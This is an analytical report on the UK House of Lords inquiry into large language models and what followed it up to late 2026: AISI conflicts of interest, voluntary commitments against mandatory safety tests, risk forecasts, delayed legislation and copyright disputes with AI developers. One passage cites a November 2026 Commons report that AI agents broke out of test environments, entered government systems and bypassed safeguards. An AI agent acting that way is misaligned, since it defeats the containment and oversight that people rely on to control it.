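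The committee said there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy. It praised his commitment to public service and acknowledged his financial loss, but complained that the public had too little information about the measures and that DSIT had set no deadline for confirming that they were complete. For future high-profile AI roles, it recommended that the government publish the types of measures it was arranging, then confirm within six months of the appointment that they were in place.

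### The government's replies

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, answered on 17 April 2024. On competition, Donelan (2024) pointed to a bill that would give the Competition and Markets Authority new powers in digital markets. She agreed that open-source AI would be important for competition, and promised that any future rules for highly capable models would try to avoid harming valuable open-source work. She also said that everybody who joined AISI's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, and that the institute dealt with these under a process agreed with the Permanent Secretary.

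The committee had asked for a public statement, which is different from a declaration to the department. Donelan did not accept or reject the six-month deadline. Nor did she say whether DSIT would measure how policies affect competition or have people challenge its drafts. In her covering letter, she cited industry approval as a sign that the policy was working, and named Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the "key players" who endorsed it. Their approval is weak reassurance for a committee that had just warned about their influence, although companies can approve of a good policy.

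Stowell replied on 2 May, the day Parliament published the response. Stowell (2024) welcomed the government's work with the open-source community but said the committee was disappointed to find no public commitment to stronger measures against capture, which had to "go beyond declaring interests". She wanted competition considered in the design and review of each new policy and standard, with structured criticism from inside and outside government. She added that even an unfounded impression that policymakers and technology leaders were too close could do lasting damage to public trust.

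Her argument about impressions is sound but incomplete, because a company that loses an argument about regulation can also create an impression of capture by accusing its rivals of it. Records of how officials reached a decision would help the public judge the accusation.

On 16 May Donelan replied that promoting competition and innovation in digital markets was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. She said ministers would consider whether new AI laws would unduly harm competition before making them. This partly meets the committee's first recommendation, but the plan covered digital markets in general, and a promise to consider competition is weaker than a requirement to measure it. The bill she had mentioned, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, became law eight days later. It allows the Competition and Markets Authority to impose specific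 requirements on firms with substantial and entrenched power in a digital market, which could help small AI companies without an AI-specific law.

Donelan also described the government's discussions with the open-source community, including OpenUK, Mozilla and GitHub. These discussions gave the government views from outside the leading closed laboratories. But GitHub belongs to Microsoft, as Larter had told the peers, and Microsoft wanted licences for frontier models.

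Donelan's answer on capture was that the government had reduced its dependence on outsiders by hiring experts "without compromising our impartiality". AISI had recruited researchers and engineers with experience at leading AI companies. She added that it was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation. Hiring experts does address the first premise of the capture argument, because an official who understands a test can see when a company is exaggerating. It does less to prevent groupthink if the new staff learned their methods in the same few laboratories. Because AISI had no regulatory power, a conflict of interest there could do less direct damage, but its advice could still influence the rules, since Donelan said in the same letter that the institute would provide "foundational insights" for the government's approach.

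### Disclosure from October 2024

Labour won the July 2024 general election, and that autumn the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) began to publish the kind of information that Munby had withheld. Its *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024) first appeared on 14 October. Hogarth's declaration followed on 18 October, sixteen months after his appointment and a day short of a year after Munby's letter. Under the committee's six-month rule, it would have come out in December 2023.

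The DSIT page *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists his investments in four companies that fell directly within the Taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three and in Faculty, even though DSIT did not consider that company relevant. He sold at their June 2023 value, when he took the job, so he could not profit from later events at the companies. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares. He also agreed to keep out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and out of his investment firm's decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

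These substantial safeguards support the committee's favourable view of Hogarth, but they also show why the peers wanted the details earlier. At the first hearing he sat beside Brooks of Stability AI, who said the company particularly welcomed his appointment. Hogarth was hardly promoting the firm, since he spoke about the dangers of open releases. But a member of the public watching the session could not have known that he had held shares in Stability AI, or what he had agreed to do about them.

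The committee's pressure may have contributed to the disclosure, but a freedom of information request is another plausible cause. The request, made to DSIT on 12 September 2024, asked about two shareholders in Faculty who had roles connected with the department, one of them the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford. The department's *Response* (2024) is dated 10 October, the same day that it published *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). Hogarth's declaration came eight days later. Stowell wrote to Munby again on 29 October, and UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications shows no reply.

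DSIT updated Hogarth's page when it reappointed him in February 2025. In May that year it published *Lord Willetts' declared outside interests* (2025), after he became chair of the Regulatory Innovation Office, a body meant to speed up the regulation of new technologies. DSIT had therefore partly adopted the committee's advice on transparency. It was publishing interests and, in Hogarth's case, the measures it had taken, but its letters to the committee do not commit it to the six-month deadline, to measuring the effect of AI policies on competition, or to having people challenge those policies before publication. By late 2026, Parliament had not created licences for frontier models or the data centres that train them, so the benefits Larter expected and the drawbacks Sherman feared remained untested in Britain.

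While Clifford was writing a plan for AI policy for the Labour government, he sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, an investment fund with several AI businesses in its portfolio. His published interests did not include the role, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*. DSIT told the newsletter that he had left the fund, and the fund then said he had stepped down only that week.

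Clifford later took a role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the Anthropic job as global lobbying and told the government that holding both positions created "a clear conflict of interest". Publishing his interests could reveal such an overlap, but the government would still have to decide whether to allow it.

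## The committee's conclusion on voluntary commitments

The committee warned about regulatory capture, meaning the companies' influence over the rules. It also worried that Britain had hardly any rules on the safety of advanced models and was relying on a few companies' promises. It recommended compulsory safety tests for the most dangerous models. Conservative and Labour ministers have since said that Britain would eventually need binding requirements, but it still had none in early December 2026.

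### A scale for measuring harm

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged how serious a danger was using a scale from the 2023 National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of emergencies that could hit the UK.

| Level | Economic cost | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions of pounds | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
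| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Minor | Millions | 1–8 | 1–17 |

The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million. By cost alone, it counts as a "limited" event, and a catastrophe would have to cost more than a hundred times as much.

The committee expected the immediate dangers from language models to fall between minor and moderate. These dangers were cyberattacks, terrorism, synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation, and the committee thought that models mostly made existing crimes easier and cheaper. The scale suits disinformation less well than some of the other dangers, because the committee's reasonable worst case was a national election whose result people disputed for years, which is hard to express in deaths or pounds.

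The committee was also inconsistent about what counted as a catastrophe. In its chapter on risk, it described a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody but stopped bank payments for weeks could qualify. In its conclusion, it referred to both thousands of deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. This affects the forecast because an attack that causes only financial damage is more likely than one that also kills people.

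### The three-year forecast and the missing warning signs

The committee concluded that catastrophes were "not likely within three years" but that nobody could rule them out, particularly as the next generation of models arrived and open models spread. It published this in February 2024, so the forecast runs until February 2027. Britain had suffered nothing on that scale from AI by early December 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), a statement issued on 30 November, Andy Burnham cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that AI tools had apparently helped carry out, but he described nothing close to a catastrophe.

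This gives the committee's judgement only limited support. The committee gave no number, and "not likely" could mean a chance of 2 per cent or 30 per cent. Even someone who put the risk at 30 per cent would have expected the three years to pass safely.

The forecast also fits awkwardly with the committee's next finding, which accepted McLean's evidence that no agreed warning indicators existed and called this an "intelligence blind spot". The absence of warning signs is not very reassuring if nobody knows what they look like. The committee relied mainly on expert opinion and on research suggesting that the most worrying abilities, such as agents that improve and copy themselves, did not exist yet. But it accepted that researchers were already working on the components and that sudden leaps were possible.

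John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the committee that software designers in aviation, a more mature industry, plan for faults so that engineers can find and fix them quickly. When a computer failure disrupted British air traffic control in 2014, engineers found the bug within 45 minutes. McDermid did not think anyone could yet analyse a language model this way, and wanted researchers to make doing so a priority.

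The committee asked AISI to publish, as "an immediate priority", an assessment of the engineering routes to catastrophe and the warning signs along them. It then wanted plans for countermeasures that would work on a large scale. In the government's reply, Donelan (2024) described the team AISI was building to evaluate models and an international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio was leading. She gave no date for a list of warning signs. Baroness Stowell was still asking for better warning signs when the Lords debated the committee's report that November.

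### Why the committee thought promises were not enough

The government's main safeguard in 2023 was a set of agreements with the developers. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models for research and safety. At the inquiry's last hearing on 28 November, AI minister Viscount Camrose told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the largest laboratories had agreed to hand over their safety plans and models for evaluation. The committee welcomed these commitments but gave several reasons to doubt they would last.

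Voluntary commitments apply only to the companies that make them. When Stowell asked whether Chinese companies had signed up, Camrose said they had not, at least not with Britain. The companies on his list were mostly American, though Mistral AI is French. The committee thought it naïve to assume that dangerous models would come only from countries whose goodwill Britain could count on.

This is a good argument against relying on promises, but it also shows a weakness in the committee's alternative. Parliament could forbid a Chinese company to sell an untested model in Britain and order British websites to take the model down, but it could not stop the company from building the model or a criminal abroad from using it against British targets. The case for compulsory tests is therefore stronger for American developers, which have British offices and customers, than for developers in the countries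 that worried the committee most.

A voluntary commitment can also lapse when a company's owners or leaders change. The committee had just lost a witness because of the crisis at OpenAI, and it cited that crisis as proof that the people with whom the government makes deals "can change overnight" and that their successors might think differently. It added that after 25 years of disputes and lawsuits over technology, nobody should expect the friendly relations of 2023 to last for ever.

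The committee's most practical worry was what ministers could do if a company refused to cooperate. The Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose about this. Camrose said that if the company was breaking an existing rule, the existing penalties would apply. If it was not, he said, its refusal would be "a piece of evidence" that the government needed to regulate, and quickly.

The committee said that voluntary commitments left the government unable to respond to "the sudden emergence of dangerous capabilities". For example, suppose AISI had found, two weeks before a model's launch, that the model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. AISI could have told the developer and the minister. If the developer had gone ahead anyway, the minister could have telephoned its chief executive, criticised the company in public and asked officials to start drafting a bill. Parliament can pass an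 emergency law in days, but officials would have had to write it from scratch, and if the developer had published the weights, thousands of people could have downloaded them before the first vote.

In its summary, the committee said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve". In the chapter on regulation, it said more cautiously that it would be naïve to think they would be enough "in the long-term". The second version fits the committee's evidence better, because in 2023 the agreements were giving a new government team access to models it had no legal right to see. The committee did not suggest abandoning the agreements while Parliament worked on something stronger.

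### The tests the committee proposed

The committee wanted the government to develop mandatory safety tests for what it called "high-risk high-impact models". It did not define the term, but it discussed how officials might decide which models qualify, using size, computing power, cost, general ability, or the ability to do something specific and dangerous. The committee said none of these was a perfect guide. Size and computing power are easy to measure, but a small model trained heavily on virology could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. The committee recognised that capability matters most, but officials may not know what a model can do until someone has tested it.

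It therefore suggested a combination of measures that could change with the technology. In practice, a regulator might give a short set of capability tests to every model above a certain level of computing power. Only models that did worryingly well would then need the full examination. Officials could also test a smaller model if they had a particular reason to suspect it.

AISI would develop the criteria and benchmarks with industry, regulators and civil society. The committee did not say who would run the tests, but it expected developers to share the results with the government, which suggests that developers would often do the testing themselves. If so, companies would still partly be marking their own homework, as Ian Hogarth had described it. In the same chapter, the committee proposed accredited standards for language models and private auditors to check them, as in finance, but it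 did not say whether those auditors would check the tests for dangerous capabilities.

The timing of the tests is clearer, because a power to suspend a model's release makes sense only if someone has tested the model beforehand. The committee did not propose tests during training, or before a company lets its own staff use a model. That limit was reasonable in early 2024, when most of the dangers the peers had heard about began with a member of the public using a chatbot. It looks less adequate for agents that can do damage from inside a company's own systems.

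The committee's proposal went furthest in asking for clearly defined powers to make developers follow safety recommendations, suspend a release, recall a model from the market, and order websites to take it down, "in the event of a credible threat to public safety". It specified no penalties or appeals procedure. Adriano Koshiyama, chief executive of the audit firm Holistic AI, warned that agreeing on a pass mark would be hard, particularly if developers had the skills to build safeguards while their customers bore most of the consequences of failure. The power to suspend would probably be the most useful of the four, since a recall or take-down order would come too late for an open model.

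The committee had an American precedent in the executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the US government before making the systems public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that a legal requirement can also be short-lived if it depends on one leader's signature. An act of Parliament would be harder to undo than an executive order.

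However, the committee concluded that "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" was not yet appropriate, because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great. Ministers would presumably still need some new law before they could stop a company from releasing its product. A short act, an amendment to an existing act or a broader AI law that included the tests would be consistent with the committee's conclusion, but the committee did not choose between these options. The government could therefore agree that it was too early for a law on language models and postpone the tests as well.

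### Compulsory tests and the complaint about too much safety

The same committee complained that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of AI safety", by which it mainly meant a focus on unlikely but very severe dangers. It wanted more effort on commercial opportunities, academic research and everyday harms such as discrimination. Camrose partly accepted the description. He told the peers that the tone of the March 2023 White Paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, and that safety had then dominated the government's statements because of its work on the Bletchley summit and AISI. But he did not think ministers had to choose between innovation and safety, because people would not adopt AI unless they could trust it.

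The funding and staffing figures support the committee's complaint. AISI had about £65 million a year, while the central team meant to help every UK regulator with AI had 23 people. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which deals with discrimination, had no specialists in AI governance and no data scientists.

The committee could also ask for compulsory tests without contradicting itself, because the tests would apply to only a few models and developers would probably pay for much of the work. Its instructions to AISI are harder to reconcile with a shift away from high-stakes safety. Besides the tests and the warning signs, it asked the institute to find ways to track open models after release, review when it was safe to publish weights, encourage developers to make systems safe by design, and develop methods for detecting harm to society. Only the last of these is mainly about everyday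 harms.

On existential risk, the committee went further and called wider concerns "exaggerated" in its summary. Its chapter on risk is more careful, judging it "almost certain" that no existential disaster would happen within three years and "highly likely" that none would happen within ten, but accepting that there was a "remote chance". British intelligence analysts use these phrases for specific ranges of probability, such as roughly 80 to 90 per cent for "highly likely" and 5 per cent or less for a "remote chance". The committee did not say that it was using them in this sense. If it was, it left a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an existential disaster within ten years, and the concerns would not be exaggerated. It probably had a much lower figure in mind.

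The experts the committee cited disagreed. Blunsom was not very worried about extinction, while Russell thought language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) but were "a piece of the puzzle". He noted that they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but said he could not be certain that fixing this would take more than 20 years. The committee also cited surveys in which people in the industry put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10 per cent. Several other witnesses, including Andreessen Horowitz, had told it that talk of extinction distracted from more immediate problems.

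Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it finished the report, disagreed with part of this in the November 2024 debate. According to Hansard, he praised the report and accepted that an AI catastrophe was not imminent, but said the risk still needed "a regulatory response". He argued that AI could pose a risk of extinction, as scientists, world leaders and heads of AI companies had recognised, and that superintelligent systems would be far more dangerous than existing ones. He added that medicine and defence already had guard rails around development for similar reasons.

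Knight's position is compatible with the committee's forecast, because the time needed to make a law matters as well as the likelihood of the danger. The committee had heard that the EU began work on its AI legislation in 2019 and that the rules would not take effect until about 2025. If Britain also took six years, ministers would have four years to decide whether to start legislating against a danger ten years away. The committee's best answer is that officials' time is limited and that fraud and discrimination were already hurting people, which is a reason to give the risk a lower priority but doesn't show that anyone exaggerated it.

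### The government's reasons for waiting

Camrose told the peers that he had no "philosophical objection" to legislation but wanted evidence first. He described frontier AI as a technology "fully understood by precisely nobody". He thought voluntary testing would let the government try things out and improve them before legislating, and would keep the industry's support. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official in charge of AI regulation, added that AISI could start work at once under voluntary agreements, whereas legislation would take time.

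These are good reasons not to write detailed tests into an act of Parliament, since researchers might find a test useless within a year, but weaker reasons to have no powers at all. Parliament could give an official body the power to stop a dangerous release and let AISI revise the tests as it learned more. Camrose would still have had a point about evidence, because without an agreed test, an official who blocked a release would have had little more than personal judgement to support the decision in court.

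The government's written response partly agreed with the committee. Donelan accepted that "some binding measures will ultimately be required" for developers of highly capable general-purpose models. She also acknowledged a weakness in the voluntary approach that the committee had not stressed. She wrote that companies were competing intensely to release ever more capable systems, so the government would have to watch closely whether they were really complying. Early findings from her department's review suggested that businesses using AI could be "on the hook" for risks that began with the developer, and that the law often made it hard to hold the developer responsible.

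Even so, she said the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks and knew which countermeasures worked. She did not say whether ministers would seek the power to suspend a release or recall a model. She promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, and agreed with the committee that Britain should not wait for other countries before acting at home.

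### The Seoul commitments and Labour's promised bill

On 21 May 2024, less than three weeks after Parliament published that response, Britain and South Korea opened a second AI summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

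The Seoul commitments partly met two of the committee's objections, because a Chinese company had signed and the promises included a condition for stopping. But each company would choose its own limits, and no government could enforce them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose open models attracted worldwide attention early in 2025, was not one of the sixteen signatories.

The Conservatives lost the July 2024 election before Donelan's update was due. Labour had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government mentioned the idea in that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans, but did not announce a bill. In early November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said legislation would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

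When the Lords debated the committee's report on 21 November, Stowell's main concern was that ministers might regulate too many companies. She wanted safety tests to apply "only to the largest and riskiest models", and said that a low threshold would curb innovation and shut out new firms. She cited the rapid progress of Chinese models as a reason for having some requirements. Replying for the government, Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, so the committee and the government appeared at that point to want much the same thing.

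The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill by at least another year. They had first delayed a short bill, which would have required companies to submit models to AISI for testing, because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. They then decided to prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright. The narrow testing proposal, on which the Lords committee and the government had largely agreed, now depended on settling the much more bitter dispute over copyright.

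### Parliament's renewed demands in 2026

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator with the power to enforce it. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said that no country's approach to AI legislation and regulation was fit for purpose. The committee's proposals went well beyond those of the Lords, who in 2024 had wanted to keep the existing regulators and give them more help.

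Fear of extinction had also become more common in Parliament. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence. The government said that this was not the right approach. By October, the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

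*Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, repeated the Lords' central argument with newer evidence that AI agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The MPs praised AISI's work but noted that it depended on voluntary cooperation. Such cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone would act if AISI and a company disagreed about safety. The MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, several of which match requests the Lords had made almost three years earlier.

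| What the Lords committee asked for in February 2024 | Gap that the Commons committee found in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests | No proof of safety before release |
| Test results shared with the government | No legal power to get access to models |
| Powers to suspend a release or recall a model | No power to restrict or halt deployment |
| A review of when it is safe to publish weights | Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
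| A legal review of liability | Inadequate liability and means of redress |

The MPs identified other gaps, including weak controls on how companies train models and use them internally, no compulsory reporting of incidents, and too little protection for whistleblowers. The Lords' proposal for tests had not covered these. The MPs also recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which would apply even where nobody had yet designed a suitable test.

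The government did take one step towards legal powers in October, when it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from cyberattacks. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it in that form, it could give the Lords part of what they wanted. But ministers could choose not to use the power, perhaps to avoid upsetting a company or the American government, whereas the Lords' proposal would require tests of every sufficiently dangerous model.

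### Burnham's international plan and the argument about access

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial uses. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and asked the companies to be transparent, though for now they could still refuse.

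When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully deal with the problem, and that governments might have to introduce some safeguards before the G20 leaders met in November 2027. The government had no timetable for a separate AI bill.

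This reversed the order that the Lords committee had recommended and Donelan had accepted. The committee had supported international cooperation but said it "must not delay domestic action". McDermid had warned the committee that Britain would fall "far behind the curve" if it waited for other countries to agree. A British law that followed the summit would come at least three years and nine months after the committee's report.

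A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He also thought the problem was too international for one country to solve. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reported these comments to the BBC on 6 December. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had said testing before release should become the norm.

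Britain's access to models depended on the companies' goodwill. The Lords committee wanted a law for that reason, but Reynolds was reluctant to pass one because the companies might withdraw their goodwill. Constantin, citing a report in The Guardian, noted that officials similarly feared a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American tools.

The fear is reasonable, because a developer that disliked a British testing law could launch everywhere else first, and AISI would then see the model no earlier than the public did. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It could, but such a law would secure early access only if developers wanted British customers enough to submit their models before launching elsewhere.

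The EU offers some evidence of how companies might react. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed after its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, although developers have sometimes launched products there months late. But the EU has about 450 million people and Britain has fewer than 70 million, so a company would give up much less by staying out of Britain.

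## The companies' answers on copyright

The inquiry's best-known sentence came from the copyright dispute that helped to delay the government's AI bill. On 5 December 2023, OpenAI told the committee that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Three weeks later The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, and in early January 2024 British newspapers, including The Guardian, reported the statement. It attracted more attention than the companies' answers on safety because those were mostly assurances and plans, whereas this was a plain statement about how they made their products. Newspapers also had an interest in the subject, since developers were training models on their articles.

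OpenAI argued that copyright covers almost everything people write, including blog posts and scraps of software code. It said that a model trained only on books and drawings from more than a century ago might be "an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs. This is probably true, but the committee had asked what options existed for building models without copyrighted data, and OpenAI's answer left out the option of paying for that data. OpenAI was already paying for some. It had a deal with the Associated Press and listed licensed material as one of its three main sources, along with publicly available information from the internet and information from users and trainers. OpenAI showed that developers need copyrighted work, but not that they need to take it without permission.

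### What UK law allowed

Developers have to copy text to train a model on it, and in Britain copying a whole work normally requires the owner's permission. One exception allows text and data mining, or using software to find patterns in large collections of material, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office proposed extending the exception to commercial mining, but the government dropped the plan the following year after criticism from the creative industries and the same Lords committee.

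A company training a commercial model in Britain therefore needed a licence or another exception. Microsoft argued in its written evidence that mining publicly available works it had accessed legally should not require a licence, because copyright does not protect ideas. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property specialist at Brunel University London, disagreed. She told the committee that the exception for temporary copies was narrow and did not apply to language models.

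British copyright law also applies only to copying done in Britain. OpenAI said that it had obeyed "all applicable laws". A company that did all its training in the United States could truthfully say this without having bought a British licence. OpenAI believed that copyright law "does not forbid training", but did not say which country's law it meant or where it had trained its models.

### Lord Foster's question to Meta and Microsoft

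On 14 November 2023, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, Lord Foster of Bath said it was "pretty clear" that a company needed a licence to train a commercial product on text. He asked what Meta and Microsoft were doing to comply, excluding pending lawsuits from the discussion. Rob Sherman of Meta said he was not an expert in copyright. He said that Meta used "public data, data that is broadly available", and that the courts would take a decade or more to work out how the law applied.

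Foster asked whether this meant Meta had not used any copyrightable data. Sherman replied, "I am not the right person to address the question of specific data", and added that Meta's approach was to comply with the law. When Foster asked whether Meta should pay for such material, Sherman said he could not speak to the legal obligations. He was wary of requiring companies to negotiate with individual rightsholders or pay for content that had no economic value to them.

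Sherman was entitled to decline to answer. He was a privacy executive, authors had already sued Meta over its training data, and a guess could have misled Parliament. But his refusal left the committee without an answer from Meta, and the peers did not ask him who could answer or request a written reply from that person. They had a better chance of getting answers in a later inquiry into AI and copyright. Google sent Roxanne Carter, who leads its policy work on the subject, to a hearing in January 2026. Baroness Keeley, who by then chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said the other platforms it had invited "did not feel able" to attend.

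Sherman's phrase "public data" also needed a follow-up question, because it can mean work that is out of copyright or anything a person can find online, including a pirated novel. Foster could have asked about Books3 too, a collection of pirated books. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, had already told the committee that developers had used it, and Meta had named it as a source in its paper on the first LLaMA model.

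Owen Larter of Microsoft did not answer the question about payment either, though Foster asked him three times. He said that the EU and Japan had recently clarified that their exceptions for text and data mining covered AI training, and that the United States, Israel and South Korea had similar arrangements. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft and Meta quizzed on AI copyright* concluded that both men appeared to want Britain to change its law in the same direction.

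Among Larter's examples, the EU lets companies mine works commercially unless the owner objects, so a newspaper can still refuse. The United States has no specific exception for mining, but it has fair use, a defence that judges apply case by case. As of November 2023, no American court had decided whether fair use covered training a language model.

Larter also said that Microsoft would take on the legal risk if a customer's use of its Copilot tools produced infringing material. Foster welcomed this but said it was separate from paying the people whose work was used to train the model. Lord Kamall asked what would happen if a company did not pay and trained on less data. Larter said that a lack of good data could make models less capable, less safe and more biased. This may be right, but companies can also buy good data.

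Lord Griffiths, an author, said he had to negotiate with copyright owners who wanted payment when he quoted them in his books. He thought the issue was as much about "common decency" as anything else.

### Google DeepMind on opting out

A week later Baroness Featherstone asked Zoubin Ghahramani the same kind of question. He too said he was not a copyright expert, but he gave the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee more detail about what was technically possible. Like Sherman, he recommended robots.txt, a text file that website owners can use to tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages) which parts of a site to avoid. A newspaper could, for example, allow Google's search crawler but block GPTBot, which collects pages for OpenAI. Google had added a way for sites to opt out of having their content used to train systems such as Bard.

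A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore, although Ghahramani said Google obeyed it. It also gives control to whoever runs the website, who may not be the author. A novelist cannot edit the file on a pirate site that has posted her book, for example. Lord Knight made a similar objection in January 2026, when he told Carter that creators needed an opt-out that worked for each item. Carter replied that nothing on the internet carried a copyright label, and that there was no reliable register of who had licensed what to whom.

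Opting out also comes too late for existing models. Featherstone asked whether a model could unlearn a work if its owner won in court. Ghahramani said it was not technically feasible to remove the effect of a piece of data completely. Training adjusts billions of parameters slightly in response to each piece of text, so a developer cannot find one book in the finished model and delete it. He said companies regularly retrain their models and can leave the work out next time. Retraining does not help much with an open model, since nobody can recall the old copies.

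He also said that Google's tools could not check whether text was under copyright as they collected it. Kamall then asked him about a proposal from the information company RELX that developers keep records, which rightsholders could consult, of the protected works they use. Ghahramani called this technically challenging. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha gave the example of someone quoting a passage from *Harry Potter* in a chat message, which might then end up in a dataset that a company had obtained legitimately.

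That example shows why no list of protected works could be complete. But a developer can record which sites and collections it copied without knowing who owns every sentence in them, and such a record would have answered Foster's question about Meta. Carter told the committee in 2026 that Google could describe its data in broad categories, such as licensed or crawled material, but that listing every web address would amount to summarising the internet.

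Baroness Stowell asked Ghahramani whether his message to creators was "Suck it up, because it's going to be great out there?" He said it was not, and that their concerns were "very valid" if a model reproduced their work exactly. He said Google tried to prevent this, but "even that can be challenging". In 2026, Carter did not think exact reproduction was still possible. An adviser to the EU's highest court has since suggested that Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini chatbot infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

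### The committee's conclusion and the government's reply

In chapter 8 of its report, the committee said it was not fair for technology firms to use rightsholders' data commercially "without permission or compensation" and make vast sums from it. It did not rule on whether any company had broken the law. It said applying the law to language models was complex but the principles were clear. It also said the existing framework was failing to reward creators or stop others from using their work without permission.

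The committee used Sherman's forecast that the courts would need a decade to argue for government action. It said ministers could not "sit on [their] hands" for that long, because creators would lose income and the disputed practices would become normal. It asked the government to publish its view of whether copyright law gave enough protection and, if the law was seriously uncertain, to set out options for changing it. It also wanted rightsholders to have a way to check training data, and developers to say whether their crawlers were collecting pages for search or for AI. DMG Media, publisher of the Daily Mail, had said that publishers hesitated to block some crawlers because their sites might disappear from search results.

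The committee had hoped that a working group of developers and rightsholders would agree on a voluntary code, with legislation if the talks failed. Four days after the report came out, the government announced that the group could not agree. In its formal reply, the government declined to say how copyright law applied to language models because cases were before the courts. In her response, which the law firm Wiggin summarised in *Generative AI and LLMs*, Stowell called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". She argued that by not taking sides, ministers were in effect endorsing what the companies did.

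### What the court record revealed about Meta

The most detailed answer to Foster's question came from *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for downloading their books and training its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that about two thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and Llama 2 came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The rest included Books3, which contained the plaintiffs' work.

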